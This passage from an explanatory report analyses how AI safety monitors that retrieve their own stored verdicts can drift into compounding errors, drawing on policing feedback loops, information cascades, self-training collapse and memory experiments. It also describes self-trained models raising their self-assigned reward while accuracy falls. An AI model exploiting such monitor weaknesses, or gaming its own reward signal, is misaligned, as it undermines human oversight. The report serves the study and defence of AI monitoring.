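The same number of corrections does more good early. Chen and colleagues made a fixed number of the new records true and varied only when these arrived. The store ended up mostly false in 20% of runs when the true records came first, 33% when they were spread evenly, 40% when they came last, and 47% with none. The share of false records after two steps predicted the outcome in 12 of 15 runs, and the share at step 30 predicted it no better. This favours closely checking a monitor's first few dozen verdicts on each new kind of case, instead of spreading the same effort over the year.

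### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model's biggest simplification is that it retrieves records at random, while real systems retrieve the closest matches. When Chen and colleagues replaced random draws with an embedding search, the effect depended on how many records were false at the start. The share of runs that ended up mostly false fell by 50 percentage points when one record in ten started out false, but rose by about 7 points when nine in ten did.

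The weight also varies, because models follow closely matching precedents more than loosely matching ones. The formula has no term for the facts of past cases, so it leaves out surface twins (past cases that look like the current one but differ in substance), which can mislead a monitor even when m is 0.

The own-reading error would change whenever the developer replaced the underlying language model. If the developer trained that model on the stored verdicts, as self-trained classifiers learn from their own pseudo-labels, b itself would drift towards m. The formula also treats each kind of case separately, but a search about an email with an attachment can return a precedent about uploads. Finally, it assumes that the memory keeps every entry. Deleting old entries would let the wrong share rise or fall faster.

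### When past decisions determine where people look

So far, every verdict has gone into the memory, but in some systems what gets recorded depends on earlier decisions about where to look. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. In their simplest version, one officer covers two areas and visits one each day. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of past records. If the officer finds a crime there, the system adds a record for that area.

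If crime is equally common in both areas, this is a slow version of Pólya's urn. The split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, and the software never detects that the areas are alike. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, virtually every patrol eventually goes to the second area. If the two areas start with equal records, the next recorded crime has a 52% chance of coming from the second area, and each crime recorded there makes the next visit there slightly more likely.

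Ensign et al. simulated this with past incident counts and estimates of drug use from Oakland. For the two busiest areas, dividing officers in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the busier one, but the simulation moved towards sending 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where officers are, reduced the error but did not remove it.

Their correction discards a larger share of records from the area that police visit more often. If patrols go to one area 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the incidents that officers find there and 10% of those they find in the other area. The chance of a new record is then 0.9 × 0.1 times the crime rate in the first area and 0.1 × 0.9 times the crime rate in the second, so the difference in patrol frequency cancels out. In the simulations, patrols moved close to the correct split. The researchers note that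 the correction assumes officers discover crime at its true rate and might fail if they don't.

The same thing can happen when people investigate a monitor's alerts. Suppose the retailer's staff mostly investigate uploads because the monitor has flagged them before. They will confirm more bad uploads than bad emails even if both are equally common, and those confirmed cases will lead to more flags on uploads. The system would offset this if it recorded how likely staff were to investigate each case and gave less weight to confirmed cases with a higher likelihood. Reweighting can't make up for cases that staff never investigate, which is one reason for an audit to include some cases at random.

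This correction fixes only part of a monitor's problem. In the policing example, every record describes a real crime, and the distortion comes from where the officers were. A monitor's memory can also contain false verdicts, which reweighting does not correct.

### Agreement without independent evidence

A monitor that retrieves three matching verdicts might not have strong evidence, and economists have a well-known explanation of why. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private clue that is right with probability p, and can see earlier people's decisions but not their clues. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin.

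The first person follows their clue. If the second makes the same choice, the third should too, even if their own clue points the other way, because two earlier decisions outweigh one clue. Nobody can then infer the third person's clue from their decision, so the fourth person is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. In this pattern, called an information cascade, everyone behaves rationally, but decisions from the third onward add no new information to the record.

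When p = 0.75, the probability of ending up in the correct cascade is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)],

or about 81%. That is only slightly better than one person acting on one clue, however many people take part. If 100 people had each followed their own clue and all agreed, the odds that they were right would be 3¹⁰⁰ to 1. If 100 people agree because they are in a cascade that started with the first two, the odds are only 4.2 to 1. Even three independent people who agreed would give odds of 27 to 1.

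Stored verdicts can accumulate in the same way. If the monitor mistakenly allowed one customer list, and the next 20 "allow" verdicts each followed earlier precedents, the 21 entries contain about as much evidence as the first alone. A count of matching precedents, or a high confidence score based on that count, would greatly overstate the case for allowing the next email.

The people in this theory have two advantages over such a monitor. First, they know that others may have been copying, so even public information weaker than a single private clue can break a cascade by making someone rely on their own clue again. A monitor that sees 20 verdicts with no record of how it reached them can't discount the copies, so it may treat a long run of copied verdicts as more convincing than a short one. Second, the people have clues that are independent and usually right, whereas a monitor's fresh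 judgments are neither independent nor usually right on a kind of case it systematically misreads.

Even a little evidence from outside the loop can help a lot. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasionally making a clue public. With p = 0.75, an average of one public clue per 1,000 people raises the chance that the thousandth person is in the correct cascade from 81% to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. Those gains depend on people knowing that the public clue is new information. If a monitor stored a human reviewer's verdict in the same format as its own verdicts, the reviewer's would be just one precedent among many.

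## What self-training shows about labels a model gives itself

Researchers were using self-training, in which a classifier is trained on labels it produced itself, long before monitors had memories. It saves human labour, and its failures have been measured in detail. Only some of these lessons apply to a monitor's memory, because the mistakes in self-training end up in the model's weights rather than in a searchable store.

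### How pseudo-labelling works

The simplest form of self-training is pseudo-labelling:

1. Train a classifier on the few examples that people have labelled.
2. Use it to predict labels for the unlabelled examples. These predictions are the pseudo-labels.
3. Keep the pseudo-labels whose predicted probability is above a threshold, such as 90%.
4. Train on the true labels and the remaining pseudo-labels together, then go back to step 2.

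Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and p is the probability that the classifier gives to that label. The formula treats true labels and pseudo-labels alike. Suppose the classifier gives a photo of a dog a 70% probability of being a cat, so its pseudo-label is "cat". The loss on that photo is 0.36, and it falls to 0.11 if the probability of "cat" rises to 90%. Training therefore makes the classifier more certain of its mistake, and the next round is less likely to correct it. Researchers call this overfitting to one's own wrong labels confirmation bias.

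The threshold is meant to keep wrong labels out, but a strict one may select mostly easy examples that teach the classifier little, as *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) points out. Confidence is also an unreliable guide to accuracy in modern neural networks, according to *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023). Newer methods such as FlexMatch and FreeMatch adjust the threshold during training.

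Self-training can still make a classifier less accurate. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained one on 10,000 labelled images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, and it reached 63.9% accuracy. After basic self-training on 30,000 more images, accuracy fell to 59.2%. The same procedure helped on two easier datasets, where the first classifier made fewer mistakes.

### A few true labels in every batch

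Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) illustrated the problem in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* with "two moons", a toy dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. They gave a small network 1,000 points, with true labels for only four in each crescent. Plain pseudo-labelling divided the points with a straight line that cut through both crescents. The network had settled on a crude rule early, then trained on the labels that rule produced.

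Arazo and colleagues then tested two remedies on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten classes. The first, mixup, blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, producing, for example, a picture that is 60% dog and 40% truck. This discourages overconfident predictions. The second guarantees a minimum number of true labels in each batch, the group of examples used for a single weight update. With 500 true labels, an ordinary batch of 100 images contains about one labelled image, so the pseudo-labels dominate the loss. They raised that number to at least 16 by repeating the labelled images.

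| Method | Error with 500 true labels | Error with 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

When the same type of network learned from the true labels alone, its error was 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Those figures come from a slightly different set-up, but they suggest that plain pseudo-labelling did harm with 500 true labels and clearly helped with 4,000. The guaranteed minimum of true labels in each batch also mattered much more when true labels were scarce, but raising it from 16 to 64 in a batch of 100 increased the error from 13.7% to 19.4%.

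The remedies were less effective on another network design, where the error with 500 true labels was 29.5% even with both in place. Arazo and colleagues attribute this to the network fitting wrong pseudo-labels while failing to learn the true labels properly. Further measures against overfitting reduced the error to 10.9%.

### Scarce labels and early mistakes

Pseudo-label accuracy can drop abruptly as true labels become scarce. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) ran FlexMatch on the two moons with 20, 10, 5 and 2 true labels per class. The final pseudo-labels were almost equally accurate with 20, 10 or 5, but much less accurate with 2. This suggests that a monitor could be far less reliable on a kind of case with hardly any human-checked verdicts than on one with a handful, although the number needed will depend on the task.

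Most of the damage happened early in the 200 training iterations, and after the first 25, training corrected few of the remaining wrong labels. Wen and colleagues then clustered the points to get better pseudo-labels, which they added for just five rounds of training. These labels helped most at the start and less when added a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. Chen and colleagues also found that early corrections helped more in their store of records about an invented company, so the pattern holds for both weights and memory.

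### Using true labels to correct the teacher

Many self-training systems have two networks, a teacher that produces pseudo-labels and a student that learns from them. If the teacher never changes, the student learns its mistakes. In *Meta Pseudo Labels*, Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020) trained the teacher on how well its student did. Each round has two updates:

1. The teacher labels a batch of unlabelled images, and the student takes one training step on those labels.
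2. The updated student takes a test on images with true labels. The teacher's weights then change in the direction that would have given the student a lower loss on that test.

If θ_T and θ_S are the weights of the teacher and student, the teacher minimises

L_true(θ_S − η∇L_pseudo(θ_T, θ_S)).

The expression in brackets gives the student's weights after its one step, with step size η. The true labels therefore measure whether a batch of pseudo-labels did more good than harm, without anyone checking the pseudo-labels themselves.

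The two moons dataset consists of points arranged in two crescents. With six true labels, ordinary pseudo-labelling misclassified half the points, including some of the labelled ones, while Meta Pseudo Labels typically separated the crescents. With labels for 10% of ImageNet, a large collection of photos, Meta Pseudo Labels reached 73.9% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for the method it built on and 76.9% for training on every label.

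The advantage may be smaller with newer methods. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that when a learner already adapted its confidence threshold, adding only this type of correction did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The correction helped when the system also selected examples by usefulness.

### When self-training improves on its own labels

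It may seem odd that training on partly wrong labels can produce a classifier that is more accurate than those labels. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that it can under three conditions:

- Fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong in every class.
- Any group of examples from one class that is no larger than the wrong share has a neighbourhood more than three times its own size. Neighbours are examples that small changes, such as a slight crop of a photo, could make nearly identical. Wei and colleagues call this property expansion.
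- Neighbours from different classes are rare.

The retrained classifier must also give neighbours the same label wherever it can. Wrongly labelled examples then have many correctly labelled neighbours, and the cheapest way to make the labels consistent is to correct the wrong ones. If a is the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class, and c is the smaller of 1/a and the expansion factor, then

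new error ≤ [2/(c − 1)] × old error + [2c/(c − 1)] × μ,

where μ bounds the share of examples that small changes could carry across the boundary between classes. If 20% of each class is wrong and neighbourhoods are at least five times as large, c is 5 and the new error is at most 10% plus 2.5μ. At c = 3, the guarantee of improvement disappears.

A monitor's hardest cases break these conditions. Suppose it wrongly allows nearly every malicious upload of a certain kind, and those uploads resemble each other but few other harmful actions. Even if they are a small share of all harmful actions, the monitor also misjudges their neighbours, so expansion fails. Surface twins break the last condition because they are neighbours but need opposite verdicts. Self-training may still work in such cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

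### Drift over long streams

The experiments described so far used a fixed set of examples, but a monitor runs indefinitely. The closest equivalent in this literature is test-time adaptation, in which a deployed classifier keeps adjusting its weights to new, unlabelled inputs. A camera system might adapt this way as fog turns to rain. Tent, a widely used method, adjusts the weights to make the classifier more confident in whatever it predicts.

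*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested methods that adapt a classifier using its own predictions, on streams of 7.5 million images whose distortions changed gradually. On the easiest streams, a classifier that never adapted was right 34.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for one using Tent. All the leading methods except EATA eventually did worse than no adaptation. EATA penalises weights for moving far from their original values, but it also did worse than no adaptation with a different type of network.

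The problem had not shown up in shorter tests. On a stream a tenth as long, the method ETA was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% without adaptation. On the long streams of medium difficulty, its accuracy fell to 1.1%, compared with 17.3% without adaptation. Short testing may also explain why *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in three methods. Its stream had 256 batches, compared with more than 100,000 in those of Press and colleagues. Similarly, a monitor could perform well in its first month while drifting too slowly for anyone to notice.

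Press and colleagues' own method restores the original weights every 1,000 batches. It matched or beat every other method on average, but each reset discards what the classifier has learned. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only when the classifier's predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than they have been recently. They restore the layers nearest the output first, since wrong labels corrupt those earliest. On the hardest streams, this raised a strong method's accuracy from 12.5% to 22.2%, while resetting on a fixed schedule raised it to 15.4%.

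This alarm would suit a monitor because it needs no true labels. An operator could watch for a rising share of "allow" verdicts. But if the monitor went wrong only on outside uploads, and these were 2% of its cases, the overall share would hardly change. The operator would have to track each kind of case separately, and even then a rise might mean only that the agent was behaving better.

Another way to limit drift is to anchor the model to fixed statistics from its original labelled data. In *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2023) recorded the average and spread of the network's internal features for each class in that data. As new images arrived, they adjusted the network so that each class kept roughly the same statistics. Combining anchoring with self-training worked best, and self-training alone did much worse than anchoring alone because the shift in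 the data had made many pseudo-labels wrong.

### Language models that reward their own answers

Recent work applies the same idea to language models. The model answers each problem several times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training rewards the answers that match it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, used this method on a small Qwen model with about 17,000 maths problems. At first it worked at least as well as training on the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the self-assigned reward kept rising. With the most stable settings they found, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had reported a similar collapse.

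*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that, after 846 steps of this training on science questions, worked out the correct answers to two unrelated problems but gave "0" as its final answer to both. All its attempts gave the same answer, so each earned the full reward for agreement.

He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, this time rewarding confident answers. In 22 cases, the model became surer of its initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

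*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) seems to contradict this. It compared the weight updates that five models would receive from majority votes with those they would receive from true answers, and found that both pointed in the same direction on average. Wrong votes mostly cancelled out because they pushed the weights in different directions. In a separate test, flipping 20% of the true rewards at random did not change the average direction. Flipping 20% according to response length cut the cosine similarity with the correct direction from 1 to 0.29. When about 31% were flipped this way, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

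Batch size probably explains much of the difference. In the 25-problem test, He and colleagues trained on one problem at a time, so no other problem could offset its wrong label, whereas Wilson and colleagues trained on at least 256 problems per update. Even then, after 20 steps, training on the model's own votes had raised the accuracy of its majority answer on a standard maths test only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers had raised it to 84.5%.

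### Replacing old data or adding to it

Generative models can go through a similar decline, known as model collapse, when each one trains on the output of the one before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that quality collapsed when synthetic data replaced the real data, but not when it accumulated alongside the real data.

A simple example shows why. Suppose that a model estimates an average from n measurements, each with variance σ². It then generates n new measurements around its estimate, and the next model uses only those. Each generation adds a fresh error with variance σ²/n, so after t generations the total is tσ²/n. If each model instead uses all the measurements so far, the latest batch is only 1/t of the data, and the variance is

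(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²).

If each generation's data is added to the earlier data, the variance never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its original value, σ²/n. After 100 generations, it is 1.63 times the original value, compared with 100 times if each generation's data replaces the earlier data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) examines how widely this pattern applies.

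Researchers disagree about how much real data is necessary. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that keeping a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. *Position* (2025), a paper about what "model collapse" means, argues that such a share is sufficient but not necessary. When data accumulates, the real share falls towards zero, yet the error stays bounded.

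However, that bound covers only random errors. If every measurement in the example were also too high by a small amount d, the estimate after 100 generations would be 100d too high with replacement and about 5d too high with accumulation. This systematic error would keep growing in both cases, but more slowly with accumulation.

A monitor's memory normally accumulates, but many stores have a size limit and delete the oldest entries when full. If the retailer started with 500 precedents labelled by experts, those would be deleted first. Once they were gone, the memory would contain only the monitor's own verdicts.

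### How far the analogy holds

A wrong label in training has little effect on its own case. Wilson and colleagues found that, in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch accounted for the rest. A wrong precedent, by contrast, most affects cases that closely resemble its own. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, recorded decisions influenced near-copies of the past case nearly five times as much as they influenced other requests under the same policy.

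A precedent also takes effect at once, whereas a wrong label in training usually matters only after many weight updates. An operator can delete a precedent, but no comparably simple operation removes one label's effect from a model's weights, which is why Press and colleagues reset the whole model. Deleting a precedent does not undo later verdicts that relied on it. And if the developer trains a new version of the monitor on its stored verdicts, any mistakes among them affect the weights, where they are harder to remove.

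A monitor that retrieves its past decisions also loses much of the protection that comes from averaging. In one of Wilson and colleagues' models, the shared signal from true answers began to outweigh the noise at about 50 problems per batch. A monitor that retrieves three precedents has only three labels to average, and the search chose them because they are alike. Wei and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour methods also need correct neighbours in the actual sample, while a neural network can generalise across the gaps.

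Some of the remedies should still work. The most promising is the guaranteed minimum of true labels, which for a monitor would mean reserving one of the three places in the prompt for a precedent that a person has checked. In the earlier majority-following model, the precedents would then favour the wrong verdict only if both unchecked ones were wrong, so g(m) falls from 3m² − 2m³ to m². With an own-reading error of 70% and a weight of 0.85, the memory would settle at about 12% wrong instead of 95%. At a weight of 0.5, it would settle at 45% instead of 80%. This assumes that a correct, human-checked precedent of the right kind always exists. None will exist for a new kind of case, and the checked precedent could itself mislead for a surface twin.

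Resets and anchors also have direct equivalents in a monitor's memory. An operator can restore the memory to an earlier, human-reviewed state, or clear only the kinds of case that look suspicious, as Lim and colleagues do with layers. Restoring the whole memory would also erase useful changes, such as the arrival of a new delivery firm. Exempting expert-labelled precedents from deletion would preserve an anchor with almost no drawback.

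Mixup is harder to apply to a monitor, because blending half of one email with half of another doesn't produce a meaningful case. The nearest equivalent is to store the monitor's confidence with each verdict, so that a doubtful "allow" can be distinguished from a confident one. But a monitor is often confident about its systematic errors, and those would influence later decisions as much as before.

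The idea behind Meta Pseudo Labels may be easier to apply to a memory than to weights. Before adding a batch of new precedents, the operator could run the monitor on human-labelled cases with and without the batch, and reject it if accuracy fell. This takes extra calls to the model but no training. The test set would have to include cases similar to the new precedents, because otherwise the search would never retrieve the precedents and the two runs would give the same result.

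## Experiments with systems that store their own outputs

Few experiments have directly tested systems that retrieve their own stored outputs. One tested a monitor that retrieves its own verdicts. Several others tested agents that retrieve records of their own work, with conflicting results on whether unchecked records do harm.

### One monitor with four kinds of memory

The monitor in *AgentTrust* checks each action an agent proposes, such as a shell command or a database query, and returns a verdict of allow, warn, review (pause for a person) or block. The paper's memory experiment used 98 actions whose correct verdict depends on intent. Many of them look alike but have different intents. For example, an engineer reading a stored password to repair a crashed program may type the same command as a thief trying to break into other machines.

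| What the judge could retrieve | Correct verdicts out of 98 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 | 70% |
| Past cases with true labels | 77 | 79% |
| Its own past verdicts, unfiltered | 71 | 72% |
| Its own past verdicts, if a second judge agreed | 82 | 84% |

Another version skipped the fresh judgment and reused the verdict on the most similar stored case, like the earlier model with w = 1. It was right about 58% of the time, roughly as often as if it had always given the most common verdict. A neural embedding model did not help, and no similarity threshold made reuse 95% accurate. This version fails because the stored case most similar to a theft is often a routine action.

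The unfiltered memory most closely resembles the feedback loop. About 30% of its verdicts were wrong, yet the judge got two more cases right with it than without it. The majority-of-three model predicts a similar small gain. If the own-reading error and the share of wrong precedents are both 30%, and w is 0.5, the model predicts that the next verdict will be wrong 26% of the time, compared with the 28% observed for the judge. The match is rough because the model assumes two possible verdicts and randomly chosen precedents.

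*AgentTrust* nevertheless says this memory poisoned one category, logging and telemetry actions, where accuracy fell from 81% to 78%. Those percentages fit 22 and 21 correct verdicts out of 27, a difference of one case. The other categories together gained three correct verdicts. The experiment is too small to show whether poisoning occurred.

It also leaves out the most dangerous kind of stored mistake, a wrong "allow". The judge let no dangerous action through in any of the four conditions, even without memory, so its mistakes were presumably of other kinds, such as warning about a harmless action. A memory built from such verdicts would contain hardly any wrong "allow" that could lead the judge to let a later theft through. And since no dangerous action got through without the filter either, the result doesn't show that the filter prevents such leaks.

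### What the second judge contributed

The best result came from an admission gate, a test that a verdict must pass before the system stores it. This gate admitted a verdict only when Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging without a memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on it. They agreed on 62% of cases, and 97% of those verdicts were correct.

Out of every 100 verdicts, the gate would admit about 60 correct and 2 wrong, and reject about 10 correct and 28 wrong. It kept out more than nine-tenths of the wrong verdicts but also rejected a seventh of the correct ones. Two judges that made independent mistakes would produce about the same figures, but judges that misread the same cases would admit far more wrong verdicts.

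Opus is also the stronger model. On its own, it judged 84 of the 98 cases correctly, two more than the tested judge did with the gated memory. The system has to run Opus on a case before it can store a verdict. An operator who does that for every action already has Opus's verdict and would do slightly better to use it. The gate is worthwhile only if the memory keeps helping after the operator has stopped running Opus on most cases, which the experiment did not test. The experiment also did not test storing Opus's verdicts directly, so the gain could come from agreement between judges or from giving a weaker model a better model's labels.

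The gated memory also beat the memory of true labels, which *AgentTrust* calls the ceiling, by five cases. Chance could explain this difference, since each accuracy in the table has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, though the gain of 13 cases over no memory is probably real. Some of the "true" labels are also debatable. A second annotator relabelled the test set and reached a κ of 0.82 with the original labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

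The gate may also have improved the choice of cases, as well as the labels. It dropped the cases on which the judges disagreed, and those probably included many surface twins, which can mislead even when labelled correctly. If so, an operator might improve a memory by leaving out ambiguous precedents, even correctly labelled ones. Another reason for doubt is that *AgentTrust* does not explain how it kept the precedents separate from the test cases.

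### Letting outputs accumulate

None of those conditions tested a memory built from the system's own outputs, but the same study also simulated 30 streams of 1,500 actions each. Over a stream, the share of actions that needed the judge fell from 50% to 44%, because the system turns some verdicts into fixed rules. The judge's accuracy on intent-dependent cases rose from 71% to 80%.

But the simulation replayed verdicts recorded in advance, one set without a memory and one with the gated memory. The judge gave no new verdicts, so one mistake could not cause another. *AgentTrust* acknowledges that a replay can't fully test this feedback. The simulated system also blocked no harmless action in 45,000. This is weaker evidence than 45,000 different actions would provide, because the streams apparently draw on a test set of 189 actions, so each one recurs about 240 times.

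Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents that store their own outputs and retrieve them in later tasks. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions from health records, one plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. The agents ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each started with 100 or 180 stored records, worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, and retrieved one to four stored records for each task.

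The researchers compared four policies. An agent could keep only its starting records, store every output, store only outputs that a language model approved, or store only outputs that matched the true answer. They call the last policy human evaluation, but a program did the checking by comparing each output with the known answer. The policy therefore represents a reviewer who checks every case and never makes a mistake.

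| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that matched the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The driving agent scored 8 points lower when it stored every output than when it stored nothing new, and the health-records agent scored 4 points lower. The agents that stored nothing new still had their starting records, which came from training data, and no agent in this comparison ran with an empty memory. The table therefore shows that unchecked outputs can be worse than a small set of good examples, but not whether they are worse than no examples.

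To isolate the effect of the mistakes, Xiong and colleagues ran a further test on the driving agent, keeping the same retrieved examples but replacing the agent's stored path in each with the correct one. Performance improved immediately. When the memory stored every output, or those a language model had approved, the performance gap between the two versions widened over the run. When it stored only outputs that passed the true-answer check, the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the correct ones.

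The widening gap is the clearest sign of compounding in any of these experiments, but part of it would appear even if no mistake ever led to another. As the memory grows, the starting records make up a smaller share of it, so the agent retrieves its own flawed paths more often.

The health-records agent shows that a memory can help even when most of it is wrong. With the language model's approval as the filter, the agent stored nearly 1,800 outputs but answered only about 750 tasks correctly, so more than half of the stored outputs must have been wrong. Its accuracy was still almost double what it achieved with the starting records alone. This approval was the agent's own signal that it had finished, which probably favoured code that ran to the end. The agent can learn how to query the database from such code even if the code returns the wrong answer. A stored verdict has less of this benefit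 because it contains little to learn from except the verdict and its rationale.

### Copying or mere resemblance

Xiong and colleagues also looked at whether agents copy the records they retrieve. They compared each task with the one in the retrieved record, and the agent's output with the recorded output. The more similar the tasks were, the more similar the outputs were, a pattern they call experience-following. On the driving task, they found the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

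This is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments that switched the labels on precedents. Similar questions often have similar correct answers, so two outputs can match without one influencing the other. The graphs also plot running averages over a whole run. As a memory grows, the search finds closer matches, and any two quantities that drift upward over the same period will appear related. The paper gives no correlation coefficient. For the driving agent, its appendix defines output similarity by comparing the planned path with the true path instead of the stored one. This may be an error in the description, but as written, the measure would track accuracy.

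The test with corrected paths is better evidence, because it changed the stored outputs and kept the choice of examples the same.

### An intrusion detector that stores its verdicts

The agent that identifies network attacks is itself a monitor. It reads measurements such as packet sizes, timing and protocol flags, then picks one of 34 labels, one of which is for harmless traffic. It retrieves three similar past cases, and each record contains the agent's reasoning as well as its answer.

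The detector labelled 723 of 1,200 cases correctly (60.25%) using only its starting records, and 720 (60.00%) when it stored every verdict. Accuracy hardly changed even though the memory ended up with 480 wrong verdicts, more than a third of the total.

The precedents may have had little influence on the detector, although its accuracy did rise when they were better. Or the wrong verdicts may have partly cancelled out. With 34 labels, three wrong precedents can have three different attack labels, leaving none with a majority. A monitor that chooses between "allow" and "block" can be wrong about each case in only one way, so its mistakes match more often, and the reassuring result may not apply to it.

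The language model's check was a poor filter. It approved 983 verdicts in a run where the detector got only 728 right, so at least 255 of the approved verdicts were wrong, more than half of the detector's mistakes. Accuracy in that run was 60.67%, and the detector got five more cases right than it did with the starting records.

The check against true answers did better, with 760 correct verdicts (63.33%), but a gain of three points is modest for a perfect review of all 1,200 verdicts. One reason may be that this filter discards mistakes without correcting them. If the detector misread every case of some attack, no verdict on that attack would pass, and the memory would never gain an example of it. Storing the corrected label instead would fill that gap and take little extra work once the reviewer knows the verdict is wrong.

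### Deletion with a strong or weak evaluator

Xiong and colleagues also tested three rules for deleting records. The first deletes records that the agent has rarely retrieved recently. The second applies once the agent has retrieved a record at least five times, and deletes the record if the outputs the agent produced using it have too low an average score. The third combines the two. The evaluator that scored the outputs also decided what to store, and it used either a language model or the true answers.

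| Evaluator | Records deleted | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | None | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Language model | Rarely used | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| Language model | Poor track record | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Language model | Combined rule | 29.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% |
| True answers | None | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| True answers | Rarely used | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
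| True answers | Poor track record | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| True answers | Combined rule | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |

For the intrusion detector, deleting stored outputs by track record raised accuracy from 63.33% to 67.67% (52 more correct verdicts) when the scores came from the true answers, but lowered it from 60.67% to 53.08% (91 fewer) when they came from the language model. Deletion with the same weak evaluator lowered the driving agent's performance by 3 points and slightly improved the health-records agent's.

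The size of the memory suggests what went wrong. With the language model as evaluator, the detector finished with 1,083 records if the system deleted nothing, and 1,115 if it deleted records with a poor track record. Ending with more records despite the deletions implies that the language model approved more new verdicts, at least 1,015 compared with 983. Yet the detector got fewer cases right, 637 with deletion compared with 728 without it. Self-training showed the same pattern, with self-assigned rewards rising while accuracy fell.

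A likely cause is that the evaluator's systematic errors determined which precedents survived. An evaluator that can't recognise a certain attack may reject correct verdicts that name the attack. The system would then delete the precedents behind those verdicts and keep precedents that lead to plausible but wrong ones. Xiong and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a language model with little specialised knowledge misjudged the outputs and removed useful records.

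Even with a perfect evaluator, a sound precedent can get poor scores if it often appears beside a bad one, because the detector sees three precedents at a time. The results with true answers suggest that this is a smaller problem than a bad evaluator.

A memory can also shrink greatly without making the detector less accurate. Under the combined rule with true answers, the detector ended with 82 records, fewer than it started with, and did as well as it had with 860. The published formula for this rule deletes only records that fail both tests, but a memory that small implies that failing either one was enough. In another test, the researchers presented the tasks one kind at a time. On health records, the combined rule did better than deletion by track record alone. Deleting unused records may therefore help after a change such as a new company policy.

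All of this depends on where the scores come from. To score a precedent about customer lists, the retailer needed to know which of the later emails were legitimate.

### A memory that lasts for one evaluation

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) offers only thin evidence against storing verdicts, though it is often cited for that purpose. It introduces a different kind of judge, which decides whether software written by an AI agent meets its requirements. The paper adds the judge's components one at a time and compares its answers with the consensus of three experts on 365 requirements. Adding a memory of earlier judgments lowered agreement from 88.52% to 87.97%, a difference of two judgments. Adding a component that searched the code had earlier lowered agreement by 16 judgments.

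The researchers left the memory out of their final design. In the main text they call it detrimental, because an error in one judgment could start a chain of errors. They are more cautious in the appendix, where they report no improvement and suspect that once the judge had decided that one requirement was met, it accepted others that depended on it too readily. Both explanations are plausible, but two judgments can't support either.

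This memory also appears to last only while the judge assesses one project. The 55 projects average fewer than seven requirements each, so a mistake can affect a handful of later judgments before it disappears, whereas one in a permanent store can keep affecting judgments indefinitely.

### Agents that improve on their own outputs

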